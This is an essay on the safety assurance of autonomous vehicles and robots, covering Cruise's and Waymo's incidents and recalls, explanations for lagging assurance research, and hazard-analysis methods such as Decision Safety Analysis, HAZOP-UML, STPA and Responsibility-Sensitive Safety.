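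Cruise made matters worse by leaving the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The California DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, calling the vehicles unsafe for public operation and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Permits gave California the power to stop the service quickly, a power that Arizona's arrangements had not provided before the Tempe crash, but they did not ensure that anyone asked the right question about pulling over.

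### School buses and construction zones, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's record has no case as serious as these two, but it shows how hard it can be to fix a known failure. In September 2025 one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and a media report of the incident led NHTSA to open the October inquiry. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped for a bus, or were stopping, would sometimes move off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. New software was supposed to fix this defect.

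On 12 January 2026, a month after the recall, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not completely fix the problem. Better software alone would not necessarily have helped, because the software sent an appropriate question and a person answered it wrongly. A safety argument for the service also has to cover the remote staff, including what they can see and how quickly they feel they have to reply.

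The freeway failures are better documented. Waymo described them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six times in April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

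In the second explanation, the car may have perceived its surroundings correctly but still made an unsafe decision. Each priority presumably looked reasonable on its own, since a car should both avoid freeway hazards and keep out of roadworks. The danger came from ranking them wrongly, which separate tests of obstacle avoidance and cone recognition might not reveal. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, which also shows that a design error, unlike one driver's carelessness, can recur across all the cars that share it.

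Waymo suspended freeway trips, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, changed how they rank hazards and slowed them when they detected that they might be in one of these zones. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

The fix didn't work. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway operations on 11 November after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo voluntarily extended the halt to all its other freeway markets. The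 two recalls of its whole fleet followed about a week later, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

Waymo's city rides continued, but the company must now show the DMV that its corrections work before the restriction on California's freeways ends, which is closer to the order of events in aviation.

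## Why has the research lagged?

Cruise's cars lacked a requirement to stay put after hitting somebody. That requirement was easy to write once an accident had exposed the gap, but why so few researchers had been looking for such requirements beforehand is less obvious. Specialists have blamed the difficulty of machine learning, habits formed when systems had human operators, the distance between research communities, commercial secrecy and a shortage of money. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each implies a different pattern in the research. If difficulty were the cause, there should be many studies but few useful results, whereas if money were the cause, the number of papers should rise and fall with funding.

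### How hard is the problem?

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, wrote that formal safety assurances "still lag behind" (DARPA, 2020). It said this was largely because autonomous systems rely on machine learning, which it described as inherently unpredictable and lacking the mathematics needed to guarantee correctness.

The principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly found beneath the software standards help to locate the difficulty. Safety engineers know them as the "4+1" principles:

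- Engineers state what the software must do to control its part in each hazard.
- They preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detailed ones.
- The finished software satisfies the requirements.
- Engineers find and control any hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces.
- The "+1": confidence in the other four is in proportion to the risk that rests on the software.

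Burton and colleagues trace the assurance gaps of AI-based systems to uncertainty in the safety argument. A learned component working in an open environment adds uncertainty under all five principles. An example would be a neural network trained to detect people near blind corners, if the York package robot used one.

Even stating the requirement is difficult. "Detect people" has to cover somebody crouching behind a trolley or carrying a large mirror, and nobody can list every such case. A learned detector will also miss some people however good it is, so the requirement has to include a tolerable rate of misses. That rate depends on the rest of the robot, including its speed and whether it stops on contact. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises a week-long seminar on such problems, held in April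 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The participants considered a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction in terms, because safety is a property of the whole system, but they still needed a systematic way to turn a target for the system into targets for its learned parts.

Preserving the intent is harder still when the requirement is traced to training examples rather than code. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes these examples as the specification of a learned component. Somebody then has to show that several thousand photographs amount to "detect people near blind corners". Many projects reuse data that others collected for a different purpose. Whether the photographs cover the building adequately is also hard to tell, because every image is quite far from every other when compared by raw pixels. The faulty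 requirement behind the Warsaw crash, by contrast, was a statement that somebody could have read and questioned.

Verification can then measure how often the detector misses people in a set of test images, but a good score doesn't guarantee that it will do as well on new ones. The National Academies put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 97%, and say safety-critical systems are commonly expected to make no more than one error in a billion. The 30-million-fold difference between these error rates overstates the problem, because ImageNet scores count mistakes per photograph, including harmless confusions between breeds of dog, while safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour. A robot also captures several images of the same person and may carry other sensors. The gap would probably remain large after allowing for all this, and the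 failure rates expected of safety-critical systems are very hard to demonstrate by testing.

Engineers lack the theory they need to find hazards in the design itself. They know what to check in conventional hardware and software because they have fault models, which are tested accounts of how such systems fail. The Dagstuhl participants concluded that nobody had an equivalent for learned models. A network may learn to rely on a coincidence in its training data. If everyone in the data wears a building lanyard, for example, the network may learn to recognise people by their lanyards and then miss a visitor without one. The National Academies thought that, as of the end of 2024, engineers could not find such errors by inspecting a large network's internals.

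The "+1" principle requires more evidence as the risk rises, but engineers have little more to offer for learned components. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, they rely only on test results to argue that these components are safe, and have no established way to argue from the quality of the development process. The participants wanted to confine such components to functions whose failure people could accept, and to learn from experience there, but robotaxi companies have deployed their vehicles without waiting for that experience.

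### The semantic gap

Most of these difficulties stem from what safety researchers call the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. McDermid and colleagues use the example of driving from York to London, where a person fills in the details on the way. *Closing the Gaps*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes two trends that leave designers with more to specify: systems are taking over more decisions from people, and they are working in more open and changeable surroundings.

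The gap exists even when programmers write every rule by hand. Machine learning adds another, because engineers think about people and corners while a network works on numerical features of pixels. The Dagstuhl participants used "semantic gap" mainly in this sense. They thought that engineers might, for many complex systems, close it only by repeatedly testing the system and refining the requirements. Some requirements would then emerge only after the system was built, or even after it entered service. Waymo's discoveries about freeway construction zones in 2026 fit that description.

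These difficulties are a poor explanation for the shortage of assurance research. Interpretability is also difficult, yet it was the largest safety subject at the main machine-learning conferences. A hard problem can attract researchers if they can make visible progress on parts of it.

Difficulty also explains the state of research on perception better than it explains the neglect of decision-making. The Dagstuhl participants doubted that anyone could model neural networks formally, yet they reported successful experiments in verifying decision-making and path planning. The York researchers found that work to identify dangerous actions was missing, although engineers can do this before training a network. For example, engineers could have analysed Uber's one-second delay without any theory of deep learning.

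### A job that belonged to human factors

While people operated the machines, human factors specialists studied the quality of their decisions, and software engineers worked on making the software meet its specification. Removing the operator left neither profession responsible for studying the quality of the machine's decisions. According to Osborne and colleagues, decades of research on human decision-making, and on people working alongside robots, do not address decisions that a machine makes alone. Verification researchers, meanwhile, had always received their requirements from somebody else. If they continued to work this way, they would prove that a system met a definition of safety that nobody had examined.

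DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* points out that the older standards were written mainly for systems with a person in the loop, and that current approaches assume a system stops learning once it is in service. After a series of American workshops in 2019 and 2020, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, called the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system "a significant bottleneck for verification". They compared such requirements to the datasets used in machine learning. ImageNet gave thousands of researchers the same task and a score to beat, and a shared set of safety requirements might do something similar for verification. Without one, each group has to invent its own definition of safe behaviour or borrow a simple one.

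Several of the papers that Müller and colleagues reviewed provide some direct evidence for this account, since they assumed exact knowledge of other vehicles or a fixed set of obstacles. The York paper gives only two examples of work that took safe behaviour as known, but adds that they were not exceptions. Its own method relies on an adequate description of the operating environment, and Osborne and colleagues leave the assurance of that description outside their scope. Any single paper has to take something as given, but a gap remains when the whole literature omits the same thing.

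The missing definition of safe behaviour explains Cruise's accident much better than it explains Waymo's school bus incidents. Traffic law defines quite precisely what a car should do at a stopped school bus, but Waymo's cars still drove past.

Inherited habits can explain why the research started slowly, but other causes must explain why those habits lasted. The car industry has had a preliminary standard on unsafe behaviour by working systems since 2019, so by 2022 researchers had been told, at least in general terms, that somebody needed to define safe behaviour.

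### Do the researchers talk to one another?

Specialists most often attribute the lag to safety engineers and machine-learning researchers working separately. The National Academies found "minimal interaction" between the two groups and ranked their differences in methods, standards and culture as their study's most important finding. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the study, contrasts the error rates that the two groups accept.

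McDermid and colleagues describe the same gap from the perspective of safety engineering. They know of a few projects that link traditional safety engineering with machine learning, but say that most attention to AI safety goes to harms such as biased decisions, and that physical harm gets less attention except from standards bodies.

Research may have lagged partly because machine-learning researchers tend to study the model on its own, whereas hazards arise from the model, the machine and its surroundings together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that attention has wrongly shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". A better pedestrian detector would have been of limited use to Uber while its software ignored the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed the pedestrian's label.

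Safety engineers may avoid machine learning. The National Academies describe them as sceptical of using AI models and note that some safety standards forbid certain applications. An engineer working under such a standard has little professional reason to study how to assure the applications it forbids. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), some of the field's most experienced specialists, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, call themselves "outsiders" and say that they are neither AI researchers nor developers.

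Computer science is also divided. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes two series of workshops on nearly the same subject. One is for specialists in formal methods, who use mathematics to specify and prove what software does, and the other is for researchers on robots and software agents. The formal-methods workshops often lacked detailed, industrial-scale examples. Participants in the other series had such examples but tended not to know the latest verification techniques. Thirty people from both groups and from industry met for five days in June 2024 and found that existing academic techniques could deal with some of their problems, but that practitioners did not regularly use them.

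That last finding describes a different kind of lag. If engineers do not use a technique that already exists, another paper about it may change very little. Part of the apparent shortage of research could therefore be a failure to put existing research into practice, which publication counts would not show.

Training could keep the groups apart for another generation. Topcu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that arguably no academic programme offered the necessary mix of disciplines. York has since received public funding for a doctoral centre on the safety of AI-enabled autonomous systems. It was one of 16 universities to receive funding for doctoral centres in AI. *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, describes the others as covering subjects such as healthcare and agriculture. In 2025, the National Academies were still calling for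 graduate courses.

These sources agree strongly, but they are not independent measurements. People organise a joint workshop because they already believe that two communities are too far apart, and the resulting report is likely to confirm that belief. None of these reports includes a study of citations or joint authorship, which could test the claim by showing, for example, how often papers at safety conferences cite papers from machine-learning conferences and vice versa.

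York's guidance on machine-learning components is a counterexample, since it draws on an extensive survey of the machine-learning literature. Another is the Dagstuhl seminar, which brought employees of Waymo, Nvidia and Bosch together with academics, a NASA researcher and an American accident investigator. Troubitsyna and colleagues say that the safety of AI for autonomous systems has received significant research attention in recent years, but that the two communities have approached it differently. That is closer to poor coordination than to neglect, and it is consistent with the publication counts.

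### What do researchers gain, and what can outsiders see?

Academics need publications, and hazard analysis may be hard to publish. Reviewers can compare a new learning method's score with the previous year's scores, but an analysis of one robot in one building may offer no result that is as easy to compare, even if it prevents an injury.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The most common justifications for the work were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on earlier work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. Highly cited papers are not typical, and the sample came from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before the rise in safety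 papers at the same conferences. The study is still good evidence about which work earned recognition during the years when the York researchers noticed a dearth.

This evidence doesn't show that incentives caused the shortage of research. The incentives described by Birhane and colleagues can explain why machine-learning researchers did not take up the problem, but not why safety engineers, whose job it was, had published so little on it. Safety engineers publish at their own conferences, where a hazard analysis is a respectable contribution.

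Companies have other reasons to publish selectively. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, comparing five leading AI companies with six American universities. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as aligning and testing models, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. The paper recommended giving outside researchers more access to data from deployed systems. It covers text and image generators, so its findings are only suggestive about robots and cars. But companies that make those could have similar commercial reasons, because publishing a product's failures in service helps competitors and critics.

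Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar said that vehicle makers tend to regard training data as a competitive edge, which makes it harder for others to evaluate a model. They also reported conflicts in standards committees between engineers and "corporate voices", and thought that companies might prioritise limiting their liability over maximising safety. The seminar followed a version of the Chatham House rule, so the published summary doesn't attribute these remarks to anyone. That probably helped people from industry to speak, but readers can't check how widely participants agreed.

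Outsiders' access to material depends on the system. The researchers at the 2024 workshop worked from 11 case studies, including a low-cost underwater robot for following pipes, a drone for inspecting mines and a simulated warehouse that the US standards institute provides for a robotics competition. With material like this, a university can analyse hazards, write requirements and test a monitor. The York method needs a description of the robot's tasks and surroundings, but no confidential information from its owner.

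Simulation is a limited substitute for physical testing. In a case study of software that guides a robotic arm to grasp space debris, Farrell and colleagues report that experiments on a physical testbed revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation. Such gaps are presumably more numerous when simulating a city street than when simulating a gripper.

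Outsiders see mostly what regulators make public about commercial robotaxis. The school bus and construction-zone failures would be far less well understood without recall filings and crash reports, but these documents mostly describe failures that somebody noticed. Troubitsyna and colleagues point out that a misclassified object or a badly planned path can matter for safety even when nothing visible happens. Those events remain in the company's logs, as do most of the cases in which the car made a dangerous choice and other road users avoided the consequences.

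The National Academies recommend that developers disclose models, training data and test methods, and that independent bodies analyse incidents and near misses. Such access would mainly help researchers check whether their hazard analyses match reality. It is less clear that secrecy stopped them from doing the analyses, because outsiders can observe a hazard such as a blind junction as well as Waymo's engineers can.

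### How much money was there?

The best-documented programme is the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which employed Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid and ran from 2018 to 2023. It followed a 2016 review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity, that named assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots. The Foundation contributed £10 million and the University of York £2 million. The university credits the programme with 26 demonstrator projects, 169 peer-reviewed papers and training for more than 1,000 people (University of York, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*). The individual grants were modest. One round divided just over £1.2 million among five projects, or about £240,000 each (University of York, *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence*, 2019).

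A successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in January 2024 as a £10 million partnership and was still active in late October 2026. Lloyd's Register Foundation, in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, so the centre's £10 million should not simply be added to the earlier £12 million. If the grant includes the Foundation's original £10 million, the Foundation has added only about £3.9 million for the centre, and the rest of the centre's £10 million comes from elsewhere. York also raised £35 million, including £10.5 million of public money, for a building and research facility that covers the design of autonomous systems and communications as well as assurance.

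In the United States, DARPA launched its Assured Autonomy programme on 16 August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). The programme aimed for "continual assurance", which uses monitoring to update the evidence gathered before release as the system and its environment change. The U.S. Department of Defense still listed the programme in May 2022 (*Assured Autonomy*, 2022), but it has since ended. The research institute SRI puts its own share of the funding at 2.02 million, presumably in dollars (*DARPA Assured Autonomy*). The underwater robot in the 2024 workshop's case studies came from the same programme.

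The field has relied quite heavily on a few funders. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, started a later and broader programme, the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, in 2020. Its fixed-term grants, which have also ended, covered trust, security, governance and responsibility as well as verification, so only part of the money went to safety assurance. The US National Science Foundation's later programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was smaller. It awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in 2023 and invited another round of proposals for January 2024. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that also paid for the National Academies study, supported the programme.

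These are small sums next to the cost of building the systems. In the third quarter of 2026, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost more than a hundred times the £12 million that York's programme had for six years. That loss includes other businesses, and some of Waymo's spending must go on safety engineering that it doesn't publish. Even so, public research on assurance has had to cover every kind of autonomous system on a budget that would be small for one manufacturer.

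A lack of coordination may have mattered as much as a lack of resources. Topcu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the United States had "no national research program searching for answers". This was not literally true, because DARPA's programme had been running for three years. But DARPA serves the armed forces, and the workshop participants wanted a network of institutes that would also deal with law, education and civilian use. The University of York says in *Safe, assured and regulated robotics and autonomous systems* that its centre is the only one in the world dedicated to the safety assurance of AI, autonomous systems and robotics. The university has an interest in making this claim, and at least two Fraunhofer institutes that sent people to Dagstuhl also work on safe autonomous systems. Still, the claim suggests that few centres specialise in this field, since a similar claim about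 computer vision would be surprising.

Funding did lead to papers, to some extent. York published 169 papers over six years, or about 28 a year, which is a third of the number that Silva Neto and colleagues counted worldwide for 2021. Many of York's papers would not have met the criteria for that count, but one medium-sized programme was clearly large enough to affect the field's output. The York method for analysing decisions also came out of the grant.

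However, the timing also fits the rise of deep learning. Publications on the assurance of AI began to increase in 2016, before the DARPA and York programmes started. The new funding probably sped up a field that was already growing because the technology had become useful. The grants also don't show why decisions received less attention than other subjects, since funders paid for work on both perception and decisions.

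### Can standards keep up with software?

Research becomes routine practice through standards, which take years to write and revise. ISO 26262 appeared in 2011 and its second edition in 2018. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, took three years to go from preliminary version to full standard. The current boom in deep learning began in 2012 with the success of AlexNet, a neural network that recognised photographs. The edition of IEC 61508 that the National Academies cited in 2025 dates from 2010, and the international technical report on functional safety and AI did not come out until 2024.

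Companies can update software much faster than standards bodies can write standards. Waymo's first repair for construction zones reached all its driverless cars within six weeks of the Bay Area failures. At that pace, the company could have updated its software about 25 times in the three years that ISO 21448 took. That figure only illustrates the scale of the difference, because this repair was urgent and most updates change much less than a standard does. The repair also failed, which suggests that the speed was not entirely an advantage.

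Research reports can also be slow to appear. Farrell and colleagues published the results of their June 2024 workshop in June 2026. The National Academies study appeared in October 2025 but described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Meanwhile, Waymo's fleet more than tripled in the two years to November 2026.

Slow standards would matter less if they set goals and left the method open, because a goal such as "show that the vehicle handles foreseeable hazards" doesn't become outdated with each release. The safety argument would still need constant revision, and the Dagstuhl participants hoped for tools that could re-evaluate it automatically as software and evidence changed. The mismatch in speed explains why practice falls behind products, but it explains less of the shortage of papers, since researchers can analyse a robot's decisions without waiting for a standards committee.

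### Which explanations have data behind them?

The explanation with the strongest technical support is that learned components are difficult to assure. Engineers can measure their error rates, and they build neural networks without a specification that they can trace into the network. Whether this difficulty has led researchers to neglect the problem is a matter of judgement, and the popularity of other difficult subjects is evidence that it has not.

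There is also data on incentives, but most of it comes from neighbouring fields. The analysis of 100 papers measured what influential machine-learning research valued, and the study of corporate publications measured a shift away from problems that arise in use. Neither covers safety engineering for robots. The grants and the dates of standards are on record, but their effect on research is inferred from timing.

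Specialists most often attribute the lag to the separation of research communities, but the evidence for this is almost entirely expert opinion. They are well placed to know, and citation data could easily be used to check. The idea that neither human factors nor software engineering took up the problem of safe decisions also comes largely from experts, with support from a few papers whose assumptions anyone can read. But it is the only explanation that accounts for the specific shortage described in the York claim, the lack of work on which decisions are hazardous. The others explain why assurance in general is slow, incomplete or poorly funded, and would apply equally to a pedestrian detector.

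## How can an autonomous system's decisions be analysed and constrained?

Engineers must identify which of a robot's decisions could hurt somebody, then restrict the robot so that it avoids them. Decision Safety Analysis, the York method from 2022, addresses the first task, and two older techniques, HAZOP-UML and STPA, can also do so. The York package robot's blind corner is a convenient case for comparing all three.

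### Decision Safety Analysis

A decision is rarely dangerous in itself. Keeping up speed is fine in an empty corridor and risky at a blind corner. Osborne and colleagues therefore describe a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the robot is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings and the option it selects. Analysts look for these combinations in five steps:

1. They identify the features of the environment that matter to the decision. When a shuttle is about to enter a roundabout, a cyclist coming from the right matters and a pedestrian 20 metres behind does not.
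2. They find the points at which the robot has to decide something and list its options. The lists are short because the robot controls only its own speed and direction.
3. They combine every option with the actual state of the world and with the robot's "belief state", meaning what its software takes that state to be.
4. They work out the result of each combination and write down the hazardous ones as scenarios.
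5. They define ways to prevent or soften the hazardous outcomes, such as an extra sensor or a new safety requirement.

The results of the first two steps go into an activity diagram, a kind of flow chart that separates the robot's decisions from the questions it has to answer first. For example, the robot has to answer whether there is a blind corner ahead before it decides whether to slow down.

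At the corner, the robot can continue at its current speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait. The corner may or may not exist, and the robot may or may not believe that it does, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Osborne and colleagues tabulate 14 of them, shown here as a grid:

| Option | Corner exists, robot knows | Corner exists, robot unaware | No corner, robot believes in one | No corner, robot knows |
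|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Correct |
| Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Safe, but only because of a planning bug |
| Take another route | Correct | Safe, but based on a false belief | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Not tabulated |
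| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Not tabulated |

Osborne and colleagues use "false negative" for cases where the robot believes there is a corner but none exists. This is normally called a false positive, and "false negative" usually means that the robot missed a real corner.

The robot's belief about the corner affects which system can prevent the accident. If the robot has identified the corner but continues at full speed, the fault is in its decision, which requirements on the robot can correct. Osborne and colleagues wrote three for this case: the robot must take blind corners into account when it plans a route, slow to 0.25 metres per second when approaching one, and give audible and visible warnings. These don't help if the robot has missed the corner, so Osborne and colleagues also required the building's management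 system to enforce lower speeds near blind corners. That system can do this only for permanent corners, so they required the robot to identify temporary ones, for example by detecting that its depth camera can't see as far as usual from that spot.

The false positive led to a requirement that the robot "shall not falsely detect the presence of blind corners". In practice, this requirement would need a tolerable error rate, like the requirement to detect people. It also conflicts with the requirement to detect temporary corners, because a detector that misses fewer corners will usually raise more false alarms. Uber's engineers faced a similar conflict in Tempe and resolved it with the one-second delay.

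The speed requirement is also incomplete. In the grid, a slow approach is still hazardous, so someone has to show that a collision at 0.25 metres per second would do acceptably little harm. Osborne and colleagues leave deriving such limits to later work.

The number of combinations quadruples with each yes-or-no feature added. The York scenario also includes a stationary object in the robot's path, but the table doesn't give that object its own true-or-false value. Adding one would have produced 64 combinations, and five features would make 4,096. Analysts therefore have to keep the list of features short, and the table doesn't cover any feature they leave out.

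Osborne and colleagues obtained 32 safety requirements for the delivery service, of which 3 were for the building's management system and 29 for the robots. For comparison, they carried out a full HAZOP-UML analysis of the same task. It ran to 834 lines and took a lot of time, but produced no further requirements for the robots.

That evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one robot system in a controllable building and the method's own developers did both analyses. People who already know a robot's hazards may find it hard to analyse the robot afresh. Two analyses of the same diagrams can also agree because both miss whatever the diagrams leave out. Osborne and colleagues did not claim that the method generalises, and said they were applying it to less controllable settings, including outdoor operation.

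York's SACE guidance contains a very similar analysis but does not call it Decision Safety Analysis. In Activity 6 of the July 2026 version, Hawkins and colleagues combine nearly the same four options with whether there is an object in the robot's path and what the robot believes about it. They list stopping as a possible obstruction hazard, whereas the 2022 paper called it "safe but inefficient". They also leave the robot's belief out of the final description of a hazardous scenario, because they see a false belief as a possible cause. The same hazardous scenario therefore covers a robot that fails to detect an object and one that detects it but drives on.

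Another of their examples is an insulin pump that correctly registers a rise in a patient's blood sugar but doesn't change the infusion. Testing its sensors would not reveal this fault.

The guidance is not an independent test of the method, because all three people who wrote the 2022 paper contributed to it. The 2026 revision mainly concerned verification, so the analysis probably dates from the first issue in July 2022. Better evidence would come from engineers outside York using the method in a place they can't control so easily.

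### HAZOP-UML

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) originated in the process industries in the 1970s. A team combines each parameter of a plant, such as flow or temperature, with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". When the team combines "flow" with "reverse", for example, it considers what would happen if the product ran backwards through a pipe.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines parameters such as flow and temperature, which have no obvious equivalent in a robot. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes its parameters from Unified Modeling Language (UML) diagrams, which many software engineers already draw. These parameters include the conditions attached to each task, the messages between person and robot, and the robot's changes between operating modes.

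One of Guiochet's robots is a walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. One condition of this task is that the robot is in front of the patient. When the analyst applies the guide word "no" to this condition, the resulting deviation is that the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place. The patient may then fall. The task has nine conditions and six guide words apply to each, so the analyst has 54 possible deviations to consider.

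For the package robot, a condition might be that it has recognised any blind corner ahead. The six guide words could then produce these deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation at the blind corner |
|---|---|
| No | The robot never checks for a corner |
| Other than | It misses a corner, or detects one that isn't there |
| As well as | It recognises the corner, but the floor is also wet |
| Part of | It checks for walls but not for bags |
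| Early | It slows down long before the corner, and somebody behind walks into it |
| Late | It recognises the corner only on reaching it |

The guide word "other than" covers both of the false beliefs in the York grid. "Late" has no counterpart, because the grid records whether the robot knows about the corner but not when it found out. This gap matters because a robot that recognises a corner half a second too late may be as dangerous as one that misses it. York's fifth step should usually fill the gap, because it applies HAZOP-UML to the parts of the diagram that could contribute to a hazardous decision.

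Osborne and colleagues call full HAZOP-UML exhaustive but unfocused, and say it causes the number of states to explode. Guiochet reports the opposite from three projects, in which analysts considered 1,694, 993 and 2,520 deviations in use cases and sequence diagrams. Each study took less than half a person-month. If each of York's 834 lines covers one deviation, the York analysis was smaller than all three. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how much routine work is acceptable.

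Guiochet's figures also support the complaint about focus. In the largest of the three studies, which covered a mobile factory robot, the analyst found only 152 of the 2,520 deviations worth interpreting, and 86 led to a recommendation.

Exhaustive analysis can find hazards that experts miss, though. A workshop of safety and robotics experts had found 6 of the walking frame's 16 listed hazards. HAZOP-UML found all 16, including the risk that the frame would get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Guiochet's own laboratory trained the analysts, so this evaluation has the same weakness as York's. Guiochet also acknowledges that neither the diagrams nor the tables explicitly include conditions such as poor lighting, which would matter for a robot that uses a camera to detect corners.

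### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the harm and works towards its causes. In the first of four steps described in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard for the package robot would be failing to keep a safe distance from people. Analysts invert this hazard to get the constraint that the robot must keep a safe distance. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, whereas a HAZOP-UML analyst begins with hundreds of small deviations.

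The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller has a "process model", which is its set of beliefs, and an algorithm that selects an action based on those beliefs. This division is close to York's distinction between understanding and deciding. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during the descent. The vibration produces a false touchdown signal, so the computer believes the craft has landed and disables the thruster. The craft crashes, even though disabling the thruster would have been right if it had landed.

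In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types, which might look like this for the command to slow down at the corner:

- **Not given:** the robot enters the corner at full speed.
- **Given when unsafe:** the robot slows sharply while somebody is walking close behind.
- **Given too early or too late:** the robot starts to slow when it is already in the corner.
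- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** the robot speeds up again before it has cleared the corner.

York's grid covers only the approach to the corner, so it has no row for speeding up too soon. A HAZOP-UML analyst would find this error only if the diagrams included a condition for leaving the corner.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could arise, and how a safe command could fail to take effect. The building's management system might set a lower speed limit that never reaches the robot, or the robot might brake and slide on a wet floor. An analysis of the whole control structure also covers the central server, which could send two robots to the same corner at once. Osborne and colleagues had not yet extended their method to several robots.

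How well STPA's fourth step works seems to depend on the analyst. In *STPA Step 4*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers may get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps. Guiochet objects that STPA doesn't model the scenarios in which people use a robot, and that treating those people as "controllers" is unclear. Osborne and colleagues compared their results only with HAZOP-UML, so their evaluation can't show whether York's method improves on STPA.

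For one robot with a few options, the York grid is probably the quickest of the three and the easiest to review. STPA looks better suited to a building where several systems issue commands. Guiochet concedes that no single technique finds every hazard.

### A formula for a safe distance

Once engineers know that a decision is hazardous, they need a rule precise enough for software to follow. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague, so Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) replaced it with a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They pointed out that no standard at the time covered the safety of a car's decisions.

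RSS consists of mathematical versions of five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

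Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the rear car's response time, 2 m/s² for its acceleration and 4 m/s² for its braking, and 8 m/s² for the front car's braking. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), in the worst case the rear car covers 6.1 metres before it responds, while accelerating to 20.6 m/s, and another 53.0 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be at least 34.1 metres.

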